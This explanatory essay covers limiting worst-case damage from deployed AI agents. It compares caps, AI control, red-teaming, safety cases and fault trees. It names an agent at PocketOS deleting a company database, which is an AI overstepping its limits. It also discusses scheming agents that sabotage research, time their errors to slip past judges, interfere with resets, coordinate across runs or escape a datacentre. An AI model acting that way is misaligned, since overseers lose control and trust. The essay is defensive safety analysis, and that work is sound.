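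Bengio and colleagues argue that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. They consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a chatbot gradually damaging the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They offer this figure only for a sense of scale, because a predictor that misjudges one vulnerable user will probably misjudge others like them. In their theorem, which doesn't assume independence, they take the share of predictors that are dangerous before training, among those with similar training error, and multiply it by the largest factor by which training could increase it. They argue that both numbers are small, but acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

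The argument also leaves out misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It would not cover a chatbot that kills a patient by getting one dose wrong. And the comparison assumes that refusing to answer is safe. Someone with chest pain who asks whether to call an ambulance may die if the chatbot doesn't answer, so for such questions the owner needs a safer default, such as immediately connecting the person to a nurse.

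### Outputs that a program can check

Sometimes a person can use a model's work without trusting the model. With a *machine-checked proof*, someone states precisely what a program must do or never do, and the model writes a proof that the program complies. Separate, ordinary software then checks every step. If that checker is sound, a dishonest model can't get a false proof accepted, however clever it is.

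Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project built on *fuzzing*, in which testers feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved for every input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

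A fuzz test tries only a sample of the possible inputs, so it has the same weakness as the shop's clean test runs. The proofs cover every input in their range, including any an attacker might design. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply only to 239 entry points to the libraries, run in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A shop whose servers use another kind of processor runs different machine code, which these proofs don't cover, though it may still benefit from the bug fixes.

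Software can also do serious harm without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks the unstated rules for how it should work, and notes that these rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. For example, a shop's refund program may run smoothly while sending every payment to the wrong customer. The shop could ask for a proof that no refund exceeds the price of the order, but a program could satisfy that rule and still refund the same order ten times. To prevent this, the shop has to require that the total refunded on an order not exceed its price.

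The difficult part is therefore deciding what to prove, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such proofs. A checked proof shows only that a description of the program meets a statement of what the program should do. If the same model writes the code and the statement, it can leave harmful behaviour out of both the description and the statement, so a person should at least review the statement. Sometimes people have already written the requirements. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Such a proof can rule out many wrong results as well as crashes, provided someone has translated the standard correctly.

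A mathematician can use a proof checker to verify a theorem in a paper. Another researcher can rerun the analysis of a drug trial, but a correct calculation doesn't show that the patients existed or that anyone measured their blood pressure properly. Medical software can reject a dose above the maximum for a patient's weight, or a drug combination on a list of dangerous ones. These checks limit particular errors even if the model is hostile, but they can't establish that the patient has the disease the model diagnosed.

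### Harm that builds up slowly

A check on each output can miss harm that builds up across many outputs. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. He warns that AI could still do enormous damage there through thousands of low-stakes decisions, if people couldn't understand what each one did. Retraining would not help, because nobody would know which decisions to correct.

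Suppose a medical model slightly favours a drug that causes one extra stroke for every 10,000 patients who take it. Every prescription is within the guidelines, and a doctor with 1,000 patients on the drug would expect 0.1 extra strokes, far too few to notice. If two million people take it, there are 200 extra strokes, which a national health service could detect. If one patient in 1,000 would have had a stroke anyway, the service would expect about 2,000 strokes, give or take about 45, so an extra 200 would stand out. But the service would have to record who took the drug and know the normal stroke rate for similar patients.

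The disinterested predictor has the same weakness, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.1, just under the threshold for withholding an answer. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1.5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the answers, much as the shop's copies share one total for refunds. This is harder for advice because the shop knows exactly how much it has refunded, while the risk added by earlier answers is an estimate.

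An owner can set a firmer limit by controlling how many people follow new advice before its effects are known. If a side effect takes six months to appear, a hospital could give the model's new treatment to no more than 500 patients in that time, and then compare them with similar patients on the old one. Even the worst possible advice could then directly harm only those 500. A company can do the same with code by installing an update on a few machines first, though an attacker who has planted a fault may wait to trigger it until the update is on every machine.

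No single deployment's owner can limit total losses across an economy. A shop whose refund agent can lose at most $10,000 may consider its deployment low-stakes. But if 50,000 shops use the same model with the same settings, one trick could cost them $500 million in total. A coding model that repeats one subtle security mistake can also give thousands of companies the same weakness, while each company's review finds only a minor fault. The model's developer is better placed than any customer to notice such a pattern, and an insurer or regulator could require customers not to all rely on one model for the same job.

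## How does it differ from AI control?

An owner who can't limit what an output does, as with advice or code, has to try to catch harmful outputs before anyone acts on them. This is a large part of *AI control*, safety work that aims to keep a deployment safe even if the model is trying to cause harm. Researchers use adversarial exercises to test whether the deployment would stay safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for dealing with models that have bad aims. The company would first try to train the model to have good aims. In case that fails, it would also restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does, treating it as an untrusted insider.

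Like AI control, worst-case output analysis doesn't assume that the model is well behaved, and the two share some tools, such as a cap on the refunds an agent can issue. They differ in how much they rely on detection. If a shop's refund agent were trying to steal, a control researcher would ask how many of its false refunds the shop's checks would catch. A worst-case analyst would ask how much the shop would lose if the checks caught none of them, and would rely on detection only to determine when someone would switch the agent off.

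### Does it matter why the model does harm?

Shah and colleagues sort harms partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In *misuse*, a user asks the model to do harm. In *misalignment*, the model knowingly does harm that its developers didn't intend. In a *mistake*, the model doesn't know that its outputs will do harm. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut.

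The paper separates these two causes, misalignment and mistakes, because they need different remedies. Misalignment calls for better training, oversight and monitoring. Ordinary safety engineering should, in the paper's view, work about as well for AI mistakes as it does for human error, so the paper leaves mistakes out of its scope. It does briefly list four remedies for them: more capable models, gradual deployment, "shields" that verify an action is safe, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

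Worst-case output analysis also aims to keep the stakes low, but for every cause of harm. The burnt-out line causes the same power cut whether the agent didn't know about the maintenance, followed a hacker's instructions or did it on purpose. An owner who limits how much load the agent can put on a line doesn't have to decide whether a model can have intentions. Shah and colleagues have good reason to set mistakes aside, because they are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity, which human mistakes have very rarely caused. But a shop that can tolerate a loss of at most $10,000 has to take mistakes much more seriously.

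Ignoring the cause discards information that matters for detection. An agent that pays a customer twice by accident won't try to hide it as a thief would, so the monthly accounts will probably reveal the error. The shop therefore learns little about how many thefts a check would catch from the share of honest mistakes it catches. Control researchers assume intent because it is the harder case, and a check that catches a determined thief will usually catch honest mistakes too.

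### Models as insiders

In his October essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), also compares models to insiders, but for a different reason from Google DeepMind's. He writes that models aren't necessarily malicious, but that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised". Like a worst-case analyst, he wants safeguards that work in either case.

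Nadella's seven principles draw on both practices. Under them, companies should decide for themselves what a model can reach and do, enforce those decisions outside the model, and contain it from the start as if it were already compromised. They should also keep tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, test the whole system continually and never let a model be the only judge of its own work. According to Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Nadella told a Sydney audience in November that every agent, like an employee, needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

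None of the seven principles involves estimating how much damage a compromised model could do, or how much the company could bear. Nadella does ask for an "emergency brake", so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model mid-task. This is useful, but only once someone notices a problem, so it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which a single request deleted.

A month before the essay, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts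 Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

Rules like these may make bad behaviour rarer, but they aren't external safeguards. A worst-case analyst wouldn't rely on the rule about shutdown, and would want a way to cut off the model's access without its cooperation. The rule about reasoning could help with control, since reviewers can look for signs of trouble in what a model writes as it works. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but he warns that this reasoning isn't dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs consistently faithful. He adds that a provider's assurances, presumably including Microsoft's, don't relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on its behalf.

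### What counts as evidence

The evidence for a worst-case figure is mostly about ordinary software. It includes the payment system's settings, the list of the agent's permissions and the engineer's test of the refund cap. If the shop replaces the model but keeps the same limits, most of this evidence still applies.

The evidence for control comes from exercises in which a *red team* plays the attacker. When testing safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues would give the red team extra advantages, such as knowing exactly how the safeguards work or facing a weakened version of them, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team does. They would also keep the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. They expect to test their safeguards against misaligned models in a similar way.

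An exercise like this produces a rate, which has some of the problems of an error rate. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and the shop's checks catch all of them, then by the rule of three the checks could still miss up to 1 per cent of such attempts, and perhaps a much larger share of attempts of a kind the team didn't think of. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem than in ordinary testing, because a model playing the attacker has been told to attack and doesn't need to reveal its own inclinations. It does have to try its hardest, though.

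Shah and colleagues say that red teams can currently measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. A worst-case loss is already measured in dollars or customer records, but it does not indicate how likely the loss is. A safety case can use either kind of evidence, including a safety case that treats every error as the worst possible.

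### As models become more capable

The payment software will reject a $201 refund however capable the model is. Detection is more fragile than this kind of limit. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. They would therefore use AI to help people with oversight, and they expect monitoring to improve as AI does. Nadella also recommends having models test one another, but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another.

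Limits on damage can also weaken as models become more capable, because a model may find a gap in its boundary that nobody knew about, or write messages that do more harm than the owner estimated. The worst case should in principle cover the most persuasive email anybody could write, however capable the model is. Since nobody can estimate what that email would do, in practice an owner imagines what a clever fraudster might write. That estimate will be too low if the model is more persuasive than any fraudster.

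Owners also give better agents more to do. A shop owner whose agent has handled refunds well for a year will be tempted to let it negotiate with suppliers, and every new permission can make its worst possible output more harmful.

An owner has to repeat the tests of both damage limits and control. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps unless the computing power and research effort behind them do, which should give developers a chance to see a safeguard weakening before it fails badly. They also think AI could plausibly speed up its own development so much that developers would have very little time to react. That would be a bigger problem for control than for damage limits, because an engineer can recheck a refund cap in an afternoon, while a serious red-team exercise takes much longer.

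### What each one costs

Damage limits make an agent less useful even when it does nothing wrong. The shop's $5,000 daily cap covers about 125 claims for missing parcels. If 200 come in one day just after Christmas, 75 customers have to wait, however good the model is.

Control lets the agent keep its permissions, but somebody has to review its work. Suppose the shop drops the cap and instead uses software to screen all 2,000 daily refunds and flag 2 per cent for a person to check. At five minutes each, the 40 checks take more than three hours a day, and nearly all of them will probably be false alarms. If the shop makes the software sensitive enough to flag 10 per cent, the checks take nearly 17 hours a day, or about two full-time jobs.

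The cap is clearly the better choice for refunds. But narrow permissions can be the worse choice for an agent that maintains a company's servers, because its tasks vary so much that the restrictions would constantly interfere with its work.

### Using the two together

The shop can use a worst-case analysis to identify which outputs it has to stop, and a red-team exercise to estimate how reliably it stops them. The shared cap already keeps the loss from small refunds tolerable without a reviewer. At the other extreme, the shop should remove the agent's ability to send out the customer list. Detection is most useful for harmful actions that the agent needs to be able to take and that the shop could survive a few times.

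Suppose the shop starts supplying hotels, whose refunds can reach $50,000. A member of staff checks each large refund against the warehouse's and courier's records before the money goes out. To test this, colleagues mix 300 false requests in with the real ones, and the checker catches 291 of them, or 97 per cent. (With a sample of this size, the true share that the checker misses could be nearly 6 per cent instead of 3.)

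If the shop suspends large refunds as soon as it catches a false one, a thief can continue only until the first catch. Let c be the share of false refunds that the checker catches. The chance that the first one gets through is 1 − c, the chance that the first two both do is (1 − c)², and so on. The average number of successful thefts is therefore:

(1 − c) + (1 − c)² + (1 − c)³ + … = (1 − c)/c

At 97 per cent this is about 0.03 thefts, or $1,500. The shop also sets the payment software to allow only one large refund a day:

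| Share of false refunds caught | Average stolen before the first catch | Most that a thief can steal in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | $1,500 | $50,000 |
| 90% | $5,600 | $50,000 |
| 70% | $21,000 | $50,000 |
| None | No limit | $50,000 |

The averages depend on the checks being independent. If a forged courier record fools the checker once, it will probably do so again, and the checker may never catch the thief. The daily limit then gives the shop time to discover the fraud some other way, such as from its bank balance. Without that limit, six false refunds in one morning could use up the shop's $300,000 reserve.

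The exercise can also correct the worst-case analysis. If the red team is told to do as much harm as possible, not just to issue false refunds, it may use an output channel that the shop left off its list.

### What each side can say against the other

A control researcher can object that the worst case in some useful jobs is always intolerable. Neely points out that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on a company's treasury account, because ability and authority are separate. But someone at the company does have those rights and could ruin it. The company can require two signatures, but two people can collude, so it ultimately relies on references, audits and the threat of prosecution.

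The same is true of an agent that maintains a hospital's computer systems. If the hospital removed every permission the agent could use to do serious damage, the agent would have little left to do. A hospital that still wants the agent needs good detection, perhaps more than it would with an employee, since nobody can prosecute a model. The objection is right about jobs like this one, but owners will be tempted to apply it to agents that don't need their broad permissions. Many agents have them only for convenience, like the purchasing agent in the six-agency guidance.

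A worst-case analyst can object that detection rates are measured against today's attackers. Even a red team with the best people and models available now can't use next year's model. If the hotel checker's success rate fell from 97 to 70 per cent, the average theft would be about 14 times larger, but the most a thief could steal in a day would stay the same. Giving the red team extra advantages provides some margin, but it is hard to know how many months of progress that covers.

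Control researchers can reply that owners should repeat the exercise before adopting each new model. This is good advice for attacks by the model itself, provided the owner decides when to upgrade. It helps less against outsiders. A fraudster can forge courier records with a newer model than the shop's, so the checker may start missing more forgeries even if the shop never changes its agent.

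## How does it fit into a safety case?

Once an owner has limited the damage a deployment can do, an insurer, a regulator or the company's own board may want to know whether the limits are good enough. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries answer this question with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies.

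### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The shop's top *claim* might be that its refund agent is acceptably safe to use for the next three months. Nobody can test that directly, so the shop splits it into narrower claims. One is that the agent can't pay out more than $10,000 in false refunds before someone stops it. Another is that it can open only the record of the customer it is talking to. The shop keeps splitting until each claim is narrow enough to support with *evidence*, such as the engineer's test of the refund cap. An *argument* explains why the evidence or narrower claims are enough to establish the claim above them.

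*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation in which splitting a claim into narrower ones also requires a *side-claim* explaining why the narrower claims are enough, unless they logically imply the broader one. If the shop splits "the agent can't do unacceptable harm" into a claim about refunds and a claim about records, the side-claim is that the agent has no other way to do unacceptable harm.

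A *defeater* is a reason the case might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by whether they attack a claim, the evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. Someone might attack the $10,000 claim by pointing out that the agent can also issue store credit. They might attack the evidence because the engineer tested a copy of the payment system with different settings. Or they might accept the test but object that rejecting one oversized refund doesn't show that all five copies of the agent share a running total.

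*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a strict rule to defeaters that nobody has confirmed or refuted. The claim under attack counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. If the shop can't show that the copies share a total, it has no safety case, however good the rest of its evidence is. This gives the shop a motive to dismiss objections too readily, so *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for dismissing a defeater, which lets a reviewer check it later.

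### What the worst-case figure needs around it

Barrett and colleagues describe several ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it. Worst-case output analysis is an argument about controls, but it relies only on controls that work whatever the model outputs. Unlike an argument that the model is incapable, it can still hold after a change of model.

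The analysis gives the shop a figure of $10,000, but the safety case also has to show that the list of output channels is complete. A missing channel can make the figure wrong by any amount. No single test can prove that the list is complete, so the evidence has to come from searching for omissions. The shop can compare its list with the permissions on the agent's login, look for stray passwords, and ask outsiders to look for channels it missed. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A person involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

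The case also has to show that the safeguards work and will keep working. The cap may have passed its test in January, but in March a colleague might update the payment software or give the agent an email tool. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system. They warn against "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to approve a decision it has already made.

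They also criticise AI safety cases that rest mainly on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. A worst-case analysis does fairly well by this standard, because its main product is a change to the design. It may fall short of another standard they describe, the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires an owner to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this principle, if an engineer could halve the shop's worst case in an afternoon by switching to a rolling 24-hour cap, the shop should do it, even though it has already decided it can tolerate a $10,000 loss.

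### How confident the reader can be

A long argument needs very strong parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which the conclusion holds only if all seven parts do. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Multiplying assumes that the parts are independent. Adding up the doubts is more cautious and is valid however the parts are related. Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to 4.9 per cent, which is almost the same as the result from multiplying. With 95 per cent confidence in each part, multiplying would give only 70 per cent confidence in the conclusion, and adding the doubts would give a minimum of 65 per cent.

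A worst-case argument can be shorter. The shop's $10,000 claim depends mainly on the list of payment channels being complete, the shared cap working, and someone actually comparing refunds with the courier's records every six hours. But the shop can't be more confident in the claim than it is in the least certain of these. If it is 90 per cent sure that its list is complete, it can't be more than 90 per cent sure of the claim, however much it tests the cap.

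A figure like 90 per cent is hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues had this problem, though they thought that the effort of estimating such numbers improved the case. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate the numbers to create an illusion of rigour. The shop would do better to use the arithmetic to find its weakest claim than to present the result as a headline figure.

### A case in which every error does its worst

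The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, combines worst-case damage with an error rate. They imagine an AI company that uses an agent to do AI research in a sealed datacentre. Staff send in a question, and the agent works for a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, on what would take humans one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the staff reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data, and the company builds on the false results.

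The company trains the agent through *debate*, in which two AI models argue over an answer and a judge that ultimately relies on human judgement decides which one won. The rules should make honesty the winning strategy. Much of the sketch is an argument that continuing this training while the agent is in use could keep the share of its actions that are errors below a small value, ε. The company then has to show that an agent with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

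The error rate alone can't show this, because it doesn't measure what the errors do. An agent that wanted to sabotage the research might make errors only where the judges can't catch them, and those errors might work together. Nobody has a good way to tell where the judging fails, so Buhl and colleagues assume that a supremely competent enemy chose every error to do as much harm as possible. They argue that even then, a handful of errors would not be enough to sabotage the research.

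Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. The company can raise Z by changing the deployment. In the sketch, a separate version of the model checks each paper in several debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every one. The agent would have to make the paper's falsehoods very hard to catch, which should take many bad actions. The safety case has to show that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

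The safety case also needs to claim that its list of dangers is complete. Buhl and colleagues list three: false papers, malicious code hidden in the exported files, and the agent's escape from the datacentre. They would support the list with expert analysis of possible threats, but they work through only the danger of false papers.

### Ten errors in a thousand actions

The sketch leaves the numbers open. Suppose that sabotage takes ten bad actions, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and that ε is 0.001. On average, the agent makes one error per run. If the errors are independent, the number of errors in a run closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unrelated events. The chance of exactly j errors is e⁻¹/j!, where j! means j × (j − 1) × … × 1. Therefore:

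chance of ten or more = e⁻¹ × (1/10! + 1/11! + 1/12! + …) ≈ 0.00000011

This is roughly 1 in 10 million. With two runs a day, the chance of at least one such run in a year is about 1 in 12,000, which many companies would accept. But the result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Chance of enough errors in one run |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 10 million |
| Sabotage takes five bad actions, not ten | About 1 in 270 |
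| There is a 1 per cent chance that the true error rate is 1 per cent | About 1 in 200 |
| Errors come in groups of ten, with the same average | About 1 in 10 |

Z could fall while the agent is in use. Buhl and colleagues point out that continued training may make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent may find a way to sabotage a paper with fewer bad actions.

The error rate is just as uncertain. At a true rate of 1 per cent, the agent would average ten errors per run and would make ten or more in 54 per cent of runs. Multiplying that 54 per cent by the 1 per cent chance that the rate is so high gives 0.54 per cent. Nearly all the risk now comes from the possibility that the company is wrong about ε, rather than from bad luck. Over a year, the chance of sabotage rises to about 1 per cent, because if the rate really is 1 per cent, at least one run is almost certain to include ten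 or more errors.

A company would struggle to reduce that doubt by testing. It uses debate because people can't reliably judge the agent's work themselves, so it can't simply check a sample of papers and count the errors. Its confidence in ε has to come largely from the theory behind the training.

### Why correlation decides the matter

The largest jump in the table comes from grouping the errors, which doesn't change the error rate. If one misunderstanding always spoils ten actions, about one run in ten contains ten errors and the rest contain none, so the average is still one error per run.

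This is nearly the worst that the average allows. If more than one run in ten contained ten errors, the average would exceed one. In general, whatever the relationship between the errors:

chance of Z or more errors ≤ nε/Z

where n is the number of actions in a run. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and Z = 10, the limit is 1 in 10. To get back to 1 in 10 million without assuming independence, the company would need an error rate of one in a billion, the same tiny figure that made it hopeless to test flight software. So an error rate of 0.001 is either ample or almost useless, depending on whether errors tend to occur together.

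The errors that survive training are likely to have common causes. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by the human judges to average out during training, and worry instead about systematic ones. If the judges share a weakness for tidy results, they will keep rewarding the same kind of faked experiment, and the agent will learn to produce it. In the comments on the forum version, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a reader worried that such a system could push its judges into unfamiliar questions, where their judgement may fail. Someone from the team broadly agreed. An agent that wants to sabotage the research also has reason to save its errors until it can make ten in a single run.

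Errors can also add up across runs. If the agent could start sabotage in one run and continue it in the next, it would have a 54 per cent chance of making ten errors within ten runs, even if every error were independent. The company resets the datacentre to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. They add that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because copies of the same model could independently arrive at the same plan. The company can test the reset, but isolating the runs does not prevent this kind of coordination.

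### Gradual harm and sudden harm

Buhl and colleagues also give a version without a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. It extends Christiano's target for low-stakes deployments by adding a second term:

total shortfall = O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

As before, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. The new term is the cost of the errors that remain after training, which occur at rate ε′. Its average per decision stays the same, while the first term's average shrinks over time. For the refund agent, with ρ at $200 and ε′ at 0.001, these errors would cost up to 20 cents per decision, or $200,000 over a million decisions, ignoring the unknown constant.

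This version suits damage that builds up gradually, like false refunds. It is much less helpful for sabotage that succeeds only on the tenth bad action. After nine bad actions, the next decision determines whether the sabotage succeeds, so ρ is as large as the whole catastrophe and the formula guarantees very little.

Buhl and colleagues consider their argument "not strong with current techniques", and the forum version adds that they aren't confident its holes can be fixed. They also accept that it fails in high-stakes deployments, where one action may be enough to cause a disaster. If Z is one instead of ten, the chance of disaster in a run is the chance of at least one error, which is 63 per cent, and retraining the agent afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

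They expect the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't qualify as low-stakes. But an early version working in a sealed datacentre might qualify and still do very valuable safety research. For riskier uses, they suggest applying debate to several proposed actions before the agent carries one out. They think this might keep the error rate down but would only partly address the damage a single remaining error could do.

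### Starting from a tolerable probability

A safety case can also begin with the probability of harm that an owner will accept and divide it among the possible causes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts such a case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write some of the code for its robots, which work alongside people. The top claim is that over three months of use, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

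The team gives half of this allowance to harms that involve human malice and half to harms that don't. It then divides the half without malice equally between mistakes and *scheming*, in which the agent secretly pursues aims of its own:

1/20,000 (malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the causes don't have to be independent for the addition to work. But every harm has to fall under some heading. The team assigns a harm with several causes to its main cause, but hasn't tested this rule on mixed cases. If a hacker exploits a mistake in the agent's code, the people studying malice and the people studying mistakes might each leave it to the other.

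The shares don't have to be equal. *CENTRY* (2026) splits an allowance equally over several kinds of risk and many time steps, and notes that this is easy but not necessarily efficient. If RobotCorp expected mistakes to be much more common than scheming, it could give mistakes a larger share.

Worst-case output analysis appears in the scheming branch. The plan gives the robots physical limits that no code from the agent can override, safety settings that the agent can't write to, and a monitor that doesn't depend on the agent's software. It also includes a review process meant to catch harmful code before it reaches a robot. Suppose the agent is certain to write harmful code, the review misses it once in 200 times, and the physical protections fail once in 200 times. The chance of harm is 1 in 40,000 if the two failures are unrelated, which is exactly the allowance, but 1 in 200 if they always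 happen together. The team lists possible shared failures among its own review measures as an open and serious defeater.

The case also specifies that it applies to only one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. After any change to these, the agent may propose code but can't add it to the product until RobotCorp has repeated its checks. The shop could likewise suspend its agent's access to refunds after any change until an engineer has retested the cap.

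RobotCorp first hoped to reuse a safety case from Google DeepMind, which made the agent's underlying model. That case covered Google's internal use and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. Reviewers interpreted "severe harm" in the case as losses of more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. A shop that buys a model should also be careful about relying on the developer's safety case, because the developer may never have considered a loss that would ruin the shop.

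### What each case still has to prove

The allowances in the RobotCorp case add up correctly, but the team hadn't shown that any branch could stay within its share. It hadn't derived the 1 in 10,000 target and had yet to gather most of the evidence for the new controls. It left malice and mistakes, which have three-quarters of the allowance, to separate safety cases. Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's other systems, but the draft gives the whole scheming allowance to the code. The team knew the case was unfinished, and changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls.

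The debate sketch links evidence to conclusion more clearly, but it requires trustworthy values for ε and Z and a reason to believe that errors don't cluster. The shop's $10,000 claim requires none of these, because it holds even if every refund decision is as bad as possible. It depends instead on a complete list of channels, working safeguards and a reliable detection delay, and it doesn't include an estimate of how often the shop will lose the money.

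A limit on damage can also reduce the number of probabilities a team has to estimate. If hardware kept RobotCorp's machines too slow and too weak to injure anyone seriously, the team would no longer have to estimate how often mistakes or scheming lead to a death. The same would be true of malice if outsiders couldn't tamper with the hardware. The team would still have to estimate the chance of a $10 million loss, since faulty code in a slow, weak robot can stop a car factory for a week.

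## How does it compare with fault trees?

RobotCorp's safety case divided an acceptable chance of harm among several causes. But a mistake in the agent's code would injure someone only if the code review missed it and the robot's physical limits failed too. To calculate how failures combine, engineers draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) described the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updates their guide.

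### One payment, three failures

The tree starts with the *top event*, the outcome the engineer wants to prevent. Suppose the shop worries that a conversation with its refund agent could end in an unauthorised payment of $50,000. NASA advises engineers to work downwards in small steps, looking only for the immediate causes at each step, so that they don't skip anything. Here the money goes out only if the agent requests the payment, the cap in the payment software fails to reject it, and the person who reviews large payments misses it. All three have to happen, so the engineer joins them with an *AND gate*.

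An *OR gate* joins causes when any one of them is enough. The cap might fail because an update broke it, or because someone turned it off for a sale and forgot to turn it back on. With invented probabilities for a single conversation, the tree looks like this:

- Unauthorised payment of $50,000 (AND)
  - The agent requests it: 0.001
  - The cap fails: 0.0001 (OR)
    - An update broke it: 0.00006
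    - Someone left it turned off: 0.00004
  - The reviewer misses it: 0.1

At an OR gate the engineer adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. At an AND gate the engineer multiplies them, provided the failures are independent:

0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00000001

The chance is 1 in 100 million.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that causes the top event, but wouldn't if any one of them were removed. This tree has two. Both contain the agent's request and the reviewer's miss, and each contains a different one of the two ways the cap can fail. Their probabilities are 6 in a billion and 4 in a billion, which add up to the same 1 in 100 million. Large trees can have more than a million cut sets, so engineers find them with software and focus on the ones with the fewest failures. At PocketOS, the agent's deletion request was a cut set by itself, because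 nothing else had to go wrong for the company to lose its database.

The choice of top event changes the gates. If the top event is an honest customer not getting a refund, any one of the three checks can cause it. The agent can refuse the refund, the cap can block it or the reviewer can reject it. If these mistakes have chances of 1, 0.1 and 2 per cent, about 3 per cent of honest customers don't get their refund. A fourth safeguard would make the $50,000 theft rarer, but more honest customers would be denied a refund.

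### Assuming that the model fails

Worst-case output analysis amounts to setting the model's failure probability to 1:

1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

The chance of the payment is now 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 times higher. Reliability engineers call this ratio *risk achievement worth*. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined it in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* to find the parts of a nuclear plant that matter most for keeping its risk at the present level.

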